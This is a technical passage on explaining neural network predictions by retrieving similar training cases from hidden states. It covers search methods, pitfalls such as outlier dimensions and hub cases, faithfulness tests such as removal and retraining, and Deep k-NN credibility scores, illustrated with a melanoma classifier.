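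Yu and colleagues also found that averaging over tokens can hide relevant documents. In one setting, a method that compares gradients found 1% of the right documents when it averaged over every token, and 30% when it kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. When they also changed the loss used to compute the gradients, it found 100%. They did not test mean-pooled hidden states, but averaging seems likely to cause the same problem there. Splitting long documents into short passages before pooling should reduce it.

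A mean can also fail because of a single token. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2 and Phi-3, averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. The cause was one token near the start with an enormous hidden state, and leaving the first token out of the average solved the problem.

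Other work helps explain the failure. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the hidden states of such tokens point in nearly the same direction whatever the input. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found extreme values on first tokens and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, always in the same few entries of the hidden state. These values persist through the middle layers and fade in the last ones, so a developer who moves to a middle layer for better similarity is more likely to meet this problem. Some image networks have it too. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) describes extreme tokens that look alike across different pictures.

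### Scaling the entries and measuring distance

One very large entry in a hidden state can hide differences in the other entries. For example, the states (8000, 1) and (8000, −1) have opposite second entries, but their cosine similarity is above 0.9999999. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, so a search that works with one model may fail with another.

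*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) shows how misleading the effect can be. For each of four languages, the researchers computed the average difference between a model's hidden states for negated and plain sentences, then compared these differences across languages. In Gemma-3-4B, a single entry accounted for between 85.5% and 92.6% of their squared length. It made the model's representation of negation look almost identical in every language, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.960. With that entry set to zero, the similarity fell to 0.643. In Gemma-3-12B it fell from 0.965 to 0.673, while in the Qwen and Llama models the same correction changed it by at most 0.002. These figures describe differences between states, so they would not apply exactly to a search that compares whole states.

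The usual remedy is to standardise each entry:

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of entry $i$ over the case base and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation. In the small example, subtracting the average alone leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Deleting the large entries is riskier. In the Gemma models, removing the dominant entry hardly changed how well the researchers could make a translation negative or positive, so it seems to have had little to do with negation. But *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that extreme entries in the last layer help many language models predict common words. If a search drops an entry that the output depends on, two cases can look identical and still get different scores. Standardising avoids this because it only scales each difference $h_i - h'_i$ by a known factor. A small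 Euclidean distance therefore still guarantees similar scores, with $w_i\sigma_i$ in place of $w_i$ in the bound. But an entry that barely varies, perhaps only through noise, then counts as much as one that separates the classes.

The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity often matters less than these corrections. Searching the last hidden layer, Hanawa and colleagues found a case from the predicted class 88.0% of the time with Euclidean distance and 88.8% with cosine similarity. The two measures can still pick different cases for an individual patient.

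### Weighting hidden units by their contribution

Standardising treats every hidden unit as equally important, although some units affect the output more than others. Kenny and Keane account for this in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019) by comparing each unit's contribution to the predicted class instead of its raw value. At the last hidden layer, the contribution is the unit's value multiplied by its weight towards that class, $c_i = w_i h_i$, and the search measures ordinary distance between the lists of contributions.

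For example, a classifier might have two hidden units with output weights of 3 and 0.2. It outputs "melanoma" when the weighted sum of their activations is above 2.5 and "harmless" otherwise.

| | Hidden state | Contributions | Sum | Output | Plain distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph | (1.0, 1.0) | (3.0, 0.2) | 3.2 | Melanoma | | |
| Case A | (1.1, 2.0) | (3.3, 0.4) | 3.7 | Melanoma | 1.00 | 0.36 |
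| Case B | (0.6, 1.0) | (1.8, 0.2) | 2.0 | Harmless | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Plain distance selects case B, which the classifier labels harmless. Case A is far away by this measure only because of its second unit, which has almost no effect on the output, so weighted distance selects case A instead.

A unit in an earlier layer has no single weight towards a class, because its effect passes through other layers. Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions of these units with existing methods such as DeepLIFT, which traces an output score backwards and divides it among the units.

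The idea was tested by measuring label agreement on seven tabular datasets, such as census records and credit defaults. The weights here applied to the input columns, not to hidden units.

| Weighting | Mean label agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.911 |
| A simple linear model fitted around the new case | 0.933 |
| Effect of setting a column to zero | 0.944 |
| Effect of small changes to a column | 0.949 |
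| Products of the network's connection weights (four datasets only) | 0.954 |
| Contributions, three methods | 0.979 to 0.990 |

A second experiment used hidden states from image networks and a single neighbour. Mean agreement over five tests was 0.849 with raw hidden states and 0.996 with DeepLIFT contributions. The gain was small on MNIST, where raw hidden states already reached 0.996. It was largest on CIFAR-10, where contributions raised agreement from 0.705 to 0.984 with a large network trained on other photographs.

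Kenny and Keane favoured the weighted methods by choosing datasets on which an unweighted search does badly and removing every training case that the network misclassified. With those cases left in, agreement was lower, but the methods ranked in the same order.

We should also expect high agreement for a reason that has little to do with better explanations. In a network with several classes, the method weights each stored case towards that case's own predicted class. Two photographs on either side of the boundary between melanoma and mole may have nearly identical hidden states, but the method multiplies one state by the melanoma weights and the other by the mole weights, so they can end up far apart. Once misclassified cases are removed, a stored case's predicted class is also its label, and the search strongly favours cases whose label matches the network's output. Consistent with this,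 agreement was 1.000 on all three datasets with more than two classes, but between 0.967 and 0.991 on the four with two classes, where a single set of weights serves every case. Kenny and Keane also suggest that the additional weights in multi-class networks help to separate the classes.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) lists as an advantage that contributions find cases with the same predicted class and similar important features. This is an advantage for explaining what the classifier relied on, but the doctor may no longer see the harmless mole whose hidden state was almost the same, which is the picture most likely to make her check again. A developer can keep the advantage without losing that mole by applying the predicted class's weights to every stored case, as in the example with cases A and B.

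The best method in the tests by Hanawa and colleagues involves the same trade. It takes the cosine similarity between two cases' loss gradients, and its nearest case belonged to the predicted class 99.6% of the time. For a simple linear classifier, they show that the score equals

$$\cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

where $x$ is the input and $r$ the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. When two cases have the same label, $\cos(r,r')$ can never be negative, and when the labels differ it can. The label is thus part of the score, and a near-perfect result on matching labels is unsurprising. The method also found the right original class within the merged ones 75.3% of the time, the best result in that test, and there the $r$ term alone did no better than chance.

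### Which cases to store

The case base is usually the training data, since those cases already have labels. The neighbours found there did not necessarily affect the prediction, and testing whether they did requires retraining the model without them.

Leaving out misclassified training cases, as Kenny and Keane did for their test, makes the screens tidier. But in the clinic it would also remove the harmless moles that the classifier mistakes for melanomas, so a new mole of that kind would appear only among real melanomas. Repeated photographs of one lesion are better candidates for removal, because a single patient's photographs can fill all three places on the screen. Every record kept is also a real person's data and carries privacy duties.

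Storing a language model's training data is often impossible. The developer may keep the data secret, and even public data may contain trillions of tokens. Some language models search past text while predicting and store one hidden state for every token, but *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) notes that such a store often becomes too large. Storing one state per passage makes it much smaller. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) divided a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens into about 11 billion passages, which gives roughly one stored vector for every 136 tokens.

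For their model, Steerling-8B, the stored vectors come from a separate embedding model, which the developers had already run over the corpus to label it with topics and other concepts. To search, they average Steerling's hidden states over a passage of its output and use a small trained network to translate the average into the embedding model's space. The neighbours therefore depend on both models and on the translation between them. Madsen and colleagues call the result a scalable proxy for influence, not a faithful or causal account.

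A developer who can't access the pretraining data can search the fine-tuning data instead. These are usually available and far smaller, and much of the research relies on them. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), for example, trains embeddings to predict which examples influenced a model, but tests them only on fine-tuning data. However, a nearest-neighbour search always returns something, so if the model learned a fact in pretraining, the search will still return the closest fine-tuning examples, however irrelevant. A maximum distance, beyond which the screen shows no cases, would remove the worst matches.

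Another option is to search labelled records that the model never saw. A hospital could run its past notes through a model with public weights and search the resulting hidden states. The neighbours would be cases that the model represents similarly to the new one, which is enough for a doctor who wants to compare patients, but they could not show which training examples the model learned from.

Keyword search is a strong choice for finding text that supports a factual answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) searched the pretraining data of a model with 8 billion parameters and found that BM25, a keyword search method, was better than its own gradient-based method at retrieving passages that state a fact. The paper adds that a passage can influence an answer without stating it. Influence functions do not reliably find such passages. *Do Influence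 Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly across various tasks and recommended work on hidden-state methods, though one such method, last-token search, gave discouraging results in the test by Yu and colleagues. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) builds the link to training data into the model, which predicts each token through a few learned prototypes tied to groups of training passages.

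### Exact and approximate search

An exact search compares the new hidden state with every stored one. For a million cases with 2,048 numbers each, at four bytes per number, the store takes

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 \approx 8.2 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or about 8 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop with room to spare only if it has 16 gigabytes or more. One search takes about 2 billion subtractions, as many multiplications and as many additions. Reading the numbers from memory is likely to take longer than the arithmetic. A machine that reads 50 gigabytes per second needs about a sixth of a second per search, and a graphics processor much less. A doctor would not notice the delay.

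Exact search is impractical at Steerling's scale. Storing 1,024 numbers for each of 11 billion passages would take about 45 terabytes, and the same machine would need 15 minutes per search. Madsen and colleagues instead use an approximate index, which sorts the vectors into groups in advance and scans only the 16 groups that look closest to the query. The index also compresses each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 by cutting it into short pieces and replacing each piece with the number of a similar piece in a fixed list. It takes up 808 gigabytes and stays on disk, and each search loads only the groups it needs. At 64 bytes per case, a million cases would take 64 megabytes.

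*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) describes other approximate methods. Locality-sensitive hashing gives nearby vectors the same short code with high probability and has a mathematical guarantee on its accuracy. Randomised trees divide the space repeatedly, so a search can quickly rule out most of the store.

Any shortcut can miss the nearest case. Madsen and colleagues tested theirs by searching for 1,000 passages already in the index, and the top ten results included the passage itself 96.8% of the time. This test is lenient because each query had an exact copy in the index, whereas a real query has none and also passes through the translation step. The test also doesn't measure how often the search misses the second or third nearest passage.

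If the search misses a near neighbour, the user cannot detect the error, because the case shown instead also looks similar. With a million cases or fewer, exact search avoids this problem and takes little compute. With a larger store, the index can fetch a few hundred candidates, and the system can then rank them by exact distance if it keeps the uncompressed vectors.

### Cases that turn up for everyone

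Some stored cases appear among the neighbours of many unrelated inputs. One cause is the dot product, $\sum_i h_i h'_i$, which many search programs use because it is fast to compute. It equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, so a long vector can score higher than a shorter one with a greater cosine similarity. For example, if the new photograph's state has length 1, a stored melanoma with length 1 and cosine similarity 0.9 scores 0.9, while a stored mole with length 10 and cosine similarity 0.2 scores 2.0 and comes first.

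Hanawa and colleagues found a case of the predicted class only 57.9% of the time when they used the dot product in the last hidden layer, about 31 points less than with cosine similarity. They also found that, on CIFAR-10, several gradient-based scores that also use a dot product kept selecting the same few training images, whatever the class of the test image, because those images had exceptionally long vectors. Madsen and colleagues remove the effect of vector length by scaling every vector to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity.

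It does not remove every cause, because when states have many entries, cases near the centre of the data can be fairly close to everything, even by cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. Counting how often the search returns each stored case reveals them. If the clinic runs 10,000 old photographs through its search with k = 3, it gets 30,000 results from 16,691 stored cases, so each case should appear about 1.8 times on average. A picture that appears 300 times is worth checking. It may be blurred or badly lit, and a doctor who keeps seeing it will learn nothing about her patient.

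### Rebuilding the store after retraining

Adding a case takes one pass through the network, but retraining the network makes the whole store out of date. The new weights give every photograph a new hidden state, and entry 1,307 may no longer respond to the same thing. A search that compares a new state with old ones will still return three photographs, with no error message. The developers therefore have to run every stored case through the new network and recompute the averages, standard deviations and index. They should also store the network's version with each state, so that the search can avoid comparing states from different versions.

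At 100 photographs per second, processing a million cases takes just under three hours. Contribution weighting can add much more time. On a laptop in 2019, Kenny and Keane needed about 6,600 seconds to compute DeepLIFT contributions for 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, a million images would take about 31 hours. Weighting each new image then took up to 30 seconds, while finding its neighbours took less than a twentieth of a second. Weighting adds almost no time at the last hidden layer, where each contribution is a single multiplication.

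A rebuild can also change the explanation even when the prediction stays the same. The new classifier may still output "melanoma" for last month's patient, but the three nearest cases may be different. If the clinic might later need to show what the doctor saw, it has to save the retrieved cases with each prediction, because rerunning the search may not reproduce them.

Steerling's arrangement is easier to maintain because its 11 billion stored vectors come from a separate embedding model. After retraining Steerling, the developers could keep those vectors and would only have to retrain the small translating network. But this separation also makes the neighbours weaker evidence about Steerling itself.

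## Testing whether the retrieved cases reflect the model's reasons

High label agreement does not show that the retrieved cases are related to how the predictor reached its output. A program that ignored the hidden states and showed a random melanoma case whenever the predictor output "melanoma" would reach 100% agreement, well above the 88% that Yadav and Chaudhuri measured in the last layer of their CIFAR-10 network. Hanawa and colleagues treat label agreement as a test of plausibility, because a mismatch makes an explanation look faulty to users, and they test faithfulness separately.

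Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. Madsen and colleagues point out that models with equal accuracy may work differently inside, and that explanations of the same input can then contradict each other. For example, one skin classifier might rely on the lesion's outline and another on the ruler beside it. Both would output "melanoma" for most melanomas, and searching either model's hidden states for similar cases would return melanomas.

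Suppose the last hidden layer of the classifier that relies on rulers has only two entries. The first is high when the picture contains a ruler, and the second is high when the lesion has an uneven outline. The melanoma score is 4 times the first entry plus 0.5 times the second, and the classifier outputs "melanoma" when the score is above 2.5.

| Photograph | Ruler entry | Outline entry | Score | Output | Distance from new photograph |
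|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: harmless mole with ruler | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.25 | Melanoma | |
| Case A: melanoma with ruler | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4.35 | Melanoma | 0.20 |
| Case B: melanoma with ruler | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.80 | Melanoma | 0.14 |
| Case C: harmless mole, no ruler | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Harmless | 1.00 |

With k = 2, the screen shows cases B and A under the wrong output "melanoma". The ruler contributed 4 to the score and the outline contributed 0.25, but the doctor sees three lesions with fairly similar outlines and concludes that the outline was the reason. Case C, the stored mole with exactly the same outline, is not shown, yet the result counts as a success under label agreement.

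### Deleting the neighbours and retraining

The removal test deletes the retrieved neighbours from the training data, retrains the model and compares the new outputs with the original ones. If the neighbours mattered to a prediction, the model trained without them might predict something else.

Yadav and Chaudhuri ran this test on 500 test images from each of their two collections. For each image, they removed the nearest 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 training images, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether the predicted label had changed. They compared the results with those from removing the training images that influence functions ranked highest. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed.

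| Cases removed | MNIST, neighbours | CIFAR-10, neighbours | CIFAR-10, influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 23.2 | 19 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 22.8 | 22 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 23.4 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 19.5 | 21 |

When Yadav and Chaudhuri deleted one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs and retrained, a fifth of the predictions changed, and deleting 19 more had no further effect. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation for the changes than the deletions. A network starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can disagree about a photograph. Yadav and Chaudhuri did not report how many predictions changed when they retrained with nothing removed, or with random images removed, so we can't tell how many of the changes were caused by removing the neighbours.

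The loss figures also suggest a problem. Removing cases that support a prediction should raise the loss, but on CIFAR-10 the average loss fell by 0.41 when one neighbour was missing, and it rose for only about 30% of the images. Perhaps the original network had trained badly, so that almost any new run would improve on it.

The similar results for influence functions are weak evidence too. To save computation, Yadav and Chaudhuri tested them on only 100 images, looked for influential cases among 1,000 training examples and froze every layer except the last. They suggest that searching so few examples may explain why the two methods gave similar results.

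### Separating the effect from the noise

The usual remedy for noise is to train several times and average. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes five or more runs per training set as common practice. Five may be far too few for the removal of a single case. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of an output between runs, and $R$ is the number of runs both with and without the case, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

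$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

Suppose the melanoma probability for one patient varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and removing her three nearest cases lowers it by 1 point. Estimating that drop with a standard error of half a point takes 400 runs for this patient alone, 200 with the cases and 200 without them.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that retraining noise often hides the effect of removing one example. But the effect does exist. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) predicted how a small network's output would change without particular examples. The predictions seemed unrelated to individual retraining runs but matched the average of a very large number of runs rather well.

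*LoRIF* (2026) reduces the noise by pairing runs. The researchers chose 50 training examples at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of those examples, which makes 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. Removing an example reduced its batch from eight examples to seven and left later batches unchanged. If the clinic's classifier took an hour to train, such a test would take 106 days on one machine.

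### How many cases a prediction depends on

Even without noise, removing 20 neighbours should rarely change a prediction on CIFAR-10. *Datamodels* (2022) estimated how many training images would have to be removed before networks, on average, misclassified a given test image. The method trains networks on many random subsets of the data. For each test image, it fits a weight for every training image, so that the sum of the weights in a subset predicts the output after training on that subset. The researchers took the training images with the largest weights to find a small set whose removal should change the prediction.

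For about half of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough to cause a misclassification, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining without the chosen sets confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the test images. The researchers also chose training images by other methods, including distance between hidden states, but even the best of these required removing more than 600 images to change a fifth of the predictions. Removing 20 neighbours is therefore unlikely to have caused the changes that Yadav and Chaudhuri saw in about a fifth of their predictions.

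Neighbours do have some effect. *TRAK* (2023) removed examples from the training data of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and averaged the results over ten retraining runs. Removing the nearest neighbours of an image and its caption weakened the match between them by 0.11. Removing the examples chosen by TRAK, a method based on gradients (how the loss responds to small changes in the weights), had a much larger effect. Removing those chosen by TracIn, an older gradient method, had no significant effect.

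Some neighbours count against the prediction. TRAK gave a negative score to one image's nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear, which means that training on it probably weakened the match. *Datamodels* found more generally that the training images with the most negative weights usually looked like the test image but belonged to another class. In the clinic, a harmless mole that closely resembles the new lesion may have made "melanoma" less likely, yet the screen can show it as support for that output.

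### One prediction and the whole dataset

Rajani and colleagues got a clearer result by removing many more cases. They trained the language model BERT on 1,666 sentence pairs labelled, as in e-SNLI, as implication, contradiction or neither. They counted how often each pair appeared among the 16 nearest neighbours of the others, removed the most frequent 10%, retrained the model and averaged over three runs. Performance fell by 4.6 points, compared with 1.2 points when they removed the same number of pairs at random. Increasing the share removed to 30% lowered performance by another 6 points, compared with 4 for random removal.

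This result is compatible with the lack of a trend in Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment, because the two tests differ in how much data they removed and what they measured. Yadav and Chaudhuri removed at most 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training images and looked at one prediction. Rajani and colleagues removed 10% of a small dataset and measured performance over thousands of test pairs, where chance differences largely average out. Removing three photographs of melanomas with rulers leaves hundreds of similar ones from which the classifier can still learn to rely on rulers. But removing a tenth of the data may not leave enough similar cases to replace the missing ones if those were typical.

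Rajani and colleagues conclude that a prediction for a specific example is closely tied to its neighbours, but their experiment shows only that the pairs the search returns most often are more useful for training than random ones. Any other way of picking typical examples might have worked as well. A useful control would be to choose the cases with a different network's hidden states, as Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) did in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* to find the training images behind a prediction. If removing those cases harmed the model just as much, the predictor's own hidden states would have added nothing.

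A removal test can also miss cases that certainly determined a prediction, because it measures only whether the prediction would change without them. In the wrapper boxes that Su and colleagues built on DeBERTa, a vote among the nearest training examples alone determines the prediction. Yet the median number of training examples that had to be removed to change a prediction was 211 on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI. When the voting examples are removed, the next nearest ones vote instead, and most of them have the same label.

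Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, present methods for finding a small set of training examples whose removal would change a prediction. Needing to remove a large set suggests that the prediction is robust. But estimates of the set need checking. When Su and colleagues applied the methods to e-SNLI, they got a set for about 90% of the inputs, and removing it changed the decision for fewer than one input in 200. Yang and colleagues had designed the methods for tasks with two classes, and e-SNLI has three.

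### Comparing a trained network with a random one

Another test takes less computation because it needs no retraining. Hanawa and colleagues ranked all the training examples by similarity to a test input, first using the trained predictor and then using a copy with random weights. The random copy has learned nothing, so a search that reflects what the predictor has learned should rank the examples differently with each. The search passes if the rank correlation between the two lists is near 0 and fails if it is near 1.

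They also ran the two label tests described earlier. In the first, the nearest example should come from the predicted class. In the second, they merged the classes into two, and the nearest example should come from the right original class. The table gives average success rates over six datasets for five of their 14 measures.

| Similarity measure | Random-network test | Same class (%) | Same original class (%) |
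|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw inputs | Failed | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers joined | Failed | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37.2 | 30.9 |
| Cosine, loss gradients | Passed | 99.6 | 75.3 |

Joining all the hidden layers preserved finer distinctions between inputs, but on some datasets the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.7 with the random network's ranking. Much of the extra detail probably comes from the input itself, which even random layers partly preserve. The neighbours may be good comparisons for a doctor, but they are weaker evidence of what the predictor has learned.

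A search method should at least pass the random-network test, but passing shows only that it depends on the trained weights, not that it uses them well. Influence functions passed, yet they found an example of the predicted class only 37.2% of the time. They may still find influential cases, since those need not resemble the input.

The correlation also covers the entire ranking, while users see only the top few cases. Two rankings could be uncorrelated overall and still begin with the same three near-duplicates. A developer can check for this by counting how many of the displayed cases stay the same when the weights are random.

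The test with merged classes has a different weakness. A model that outputs only "animal" or "vehicle" might not use the difference between a cat and a frog, and retrieving a frog for a cat would then be faithful. Hanawa and colleagues checked that their models still distinguished the original classes. But a hidden state can contain information that the output never uses, as Madsen and colleagues note about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states. If the neighbours match in the kind of lesion, the hidden state contains that information, yet the diagnosis might still depend on the ruler.

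The ruler-reading classifier would do well on most of these tests. Its neighbours have the right label, and they would change if its weights were random. Removing two of them would probably not change the output.

### Changing the input

Cropping the ruler out of the picture directly tests whether it matters. In the example, this would lower the ruler entry from 1 to 0 and the score from 4.25 to 0.25. The output would change to "harmless", and case C would become the nearest neighbour. Covering the lesion's uneven outline instead would lower the score only to 4. The neighbours can suggest what to crop or cover, but the evidence that a feature matters comes from the change in the output.

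Rajani and colleagues found a real case of this kind. The first sentence of a pair describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second states that his feet are not touching the ground. BERT wrongly classified the pair as a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs, all labelled "contradiction", described a boxer in purple shorts, a woman in a purple dress and other people in colourful clothes. Someone comparing the pairs only by meaning might not have noticed that they all mention colourful clothes.

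The researchers hypothesised that BERT was relying on the colours and tested this with LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs to show which words affect the prediction most. The colour words were among the most influential. After the researchers retrained BERT on a larger set that included edited versions of the same pairs, it classified the example correctly and no longer relied on the colours.

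But the larger set introduced a new shortcut. The word "not" appeared in about 60% of its examples, up from 37%, and BERT began to associate it with contradiction. Its accuracy fell by 10% on pairs that contained a negation but whose first sentence implied the second. The neighbours again indicated that BERT was relying on the word, and LIME again confirmed it.

This check is also limited, because cropping may change the output just by making the picture unlike anything in the training data. Covering an equally large patch of plain skin would be a useful comparison.

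### Hidden states and gradients in language models

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is rarely practical, so recent work often compares hidden-state search with gradient-based methods instead. If both picked the same training documents, hidden-state search could replace the gradient-based methods, which need more compute.

Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Only predictions between methods that used the same kind of information consistently exceeded 75%. Predictions between methods that used hidden states and methods that used gradients were at most 65% accurate. The pattern was similar across seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

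In individual lists of neighbours, hidden states and gradients sometimes grouped texts by how the model should respond instead of by topic. Refusals of unsafe requests appeared next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. In one programming example, the nearest texts by hidden state had the same answer format as the query but no apparent connection with its content. The model may well treat these texts alike, but a user looking for the source of an answer would find them puzzling.

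The disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, because gradients have their own bias towards form. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that the format of the answer, rather than the content of the task, determines how similar two gradients are. Two examples can therefore have a high gradient score even if their tasks are unrelated.

The results of tests with known answers depend heavily on how the tests are designed. In older tests of tracing facts to their sources, hidden-state similarity and keyword search often beat gradient methods, but *DATE-LM* (2025) attributes this to words shared by the question and the source. It consistently changes the answers in the training data so that shared words no longer identify the source. In retraining experiments on this benchmark, removing the examples found by attribution methods changed the model's factual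 answers the most. Yu and colleagues describe the evidence as conflicting, since simple similarity has also matched influence functions at text classification.

A developer who wants to know which training examples a language model learned from can treat hidden-state neighbours as candidates. When the model is small enough, retraining it several times without those examples, and comparing the results with retraining after random removals, gives better evidence.

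### The objection that such explanations are unsound

Some critics think that testing the neighbours misses the main problem. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that explaining a prediction by similar cases is sound only when the predictor is a k-nearest-neighbour classifier or something close to it. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true. He quotes an explanation that begins "This decision was based on thousands of similar cases." If a neural network made the decision from its weights, that sentence is unsound because it describes a procedure the network didn't carry out.

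Dodge adds that the similar cases can contradict the prediction they are meant to explain. To explain predictions about whether defendants would reoffend, he and his colleagues had counted people with identical records in the training data. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the predicted outcome. He also objects to the use of distance, because a case a short distance away may be on the other side of the decision boundary, while elsewhere any case at that distance would get the same output as the case being explained. The user cannot tell which is true.

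The most complete reply to Dodge's objection is to make the prediction from the neighbours themselves, as a wrapper box does. The objection then no longer applies, although Dodge thinks his other criticisms might still hold. But this doesn't help a clinic that keeps its original classifier.

A more modest reply is that the model represents the retrieved cases as similar, whether or not they influenced it. Madsen and colleagues argue that this claim holds automatically if the search uses the same hidden states that produce the prediction. The clinic's system meets this condition, but Steerling-8B meets it only approximately because of its translating network.

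The modest claim is sound, and it answers the objection that the explanation describes a procedure that never took place. But the doctor learns little from it, because it is true even of cases A and B, which both contain rulers.

A third reply is to calculate how much each training case contributes to the score. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) describes representer-point methods, which write a model's output as a sum of contributions from individual training examples. For the last layer of a classifier, the sum follows from the way training ends. Suppose that training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared length of each class's weights and continues until small changes no longer reduce the total. Leaving out the constant, the score for a class is then

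$$z(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{y_i - p_i}{2\lambda N}\,(h_i \cdot h)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state of training case $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the case belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives it for that class. This treats the hidden states as fixed, although the same training data shaped them.

The formula includes similarity as the dot product $h_i \cdot h$, but the factor $y_i - p_i$ can matter more. If the classifier assigns a stored melanoma a 99% probability of being melanoma, the factor is 0.01. If it assigns 60%, the factor is 0.4, so that melanoma contributes 40 times as much as the first when both are equally similar to the new photograph. The nearest neighbours are often clear cases of their class, so the three pictures on the doctor's screen may contribute some of the smaller terms in the sum over all 16,691 training photographs.

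## Using neighbours to flag doubtful predictions and faulty data

Similar cases can warn of a mistake even when they do not explain the prediction. For example, a network might predict melanoma when the four similar cases it retrieves are all harmless moles. A warning is easier to test than an explanation, because it only requires that the prediction disagree with the neighbours' labels more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A developer can check this on held-out photographs without retraining the network.

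The number of neighbours with disagreeing labels is hard to interpret on its own, though. Three out of ten may be alarming for a classifier whose neighbours nearly always agree, but ordinary for one that works on difficult images. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) addresses this by comparing the count with the counts for held-out examples.

### Credibility and confidence

Their method starts from an ordinary trained network and works as follows.

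1. Developers run every training example through the network and store its hidden states from every layer, along with its label.
2. They set aside some labelled examples that the network did not train on, called the calibration set.
3. For a new input, the system finds the k nearest training examples separately at each layer.
4. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the disagreement score.
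5. It computes the share of calibration examples whose own disagreement score, measured against their correct label, is at least as high.
6. It outputs the label with the largest share, together with two numbers, confidence and credibility.

Write $N_\ell(x)$ for the neighbours of input $x$ at layer $\ell$, and $C$ for the calibration set. The disagreement score for label $y$ and the share that follows from it are

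$$D(x,y) = \sum_{\ell} \left|\{\,i \in N_\ell(x) : y_i \neq y\,\}\right|, \qquad p_y(x) = \frac{\left|\{\,c \in C : D(x_c,y_c) \ge D(x,y)\,\}\right|}{|C|}$$

If $\hat y$ is the label with the largest $p_y$, then

$$\text{credibility} = p_{\hat y}(x), \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \max_{y \neq \hat y} p_y(x)$$

Suppose the skin classifier had two layers and k = 5. At the first layer, four neighbours of a new photograph are melanomas and one is a mole. At the second, three are melanomas and two are moles. The disagreement score is 1 + 2 = 3 for "melanoma" and 4 + 3 = 7 for "mole". Ten calibration photographs have scores of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8. Four of them are 3 or higher, so the share for "melanoma" is 0.4. Only one is 7 or higher, so the share for "mole" is 0.1. The system outputs "melanoma" with a credibility of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9.

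The credibility of 0.4 means that four in ten held-out photographs had at least as many neighbours contradicting their correct diagnosis as this one has contradicting "melanoma", so this photograph is not unusual. The confidence of 0.9 means that only one in ten had at least as many neighbours contradicting their correct diagnosis as this one has contradicting "mole", so "mole" would be a surprising answer. Neither number is the probability that the patient has melanoma.

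A prediction can have high confidence but low credibility. Suppose the neighbours in the first layer are two melanomas, two moles and an age spot, and those in the second are two melanomas, one mole and two age spots. The scores are 6 for melanoma and 7 for both mole and age spot. Only one calibration score is 6 or higher, and it is at least 7, so all three labels get 0.1. Credibility is therefore 0.1, but confidence is 0.9 because the other two labels also fit badly. A warning should therefore use credibility.

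Calibration also limits the number of false alarms. If new photographs come from the same source as the held-out ones, the score for the correct label is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out scores. At most about 10% of familiar inputs can then have a credibility of 0.1 or less with 750 calibration examples, or 18% with only ten. Calibration doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar input will get a low credibility.

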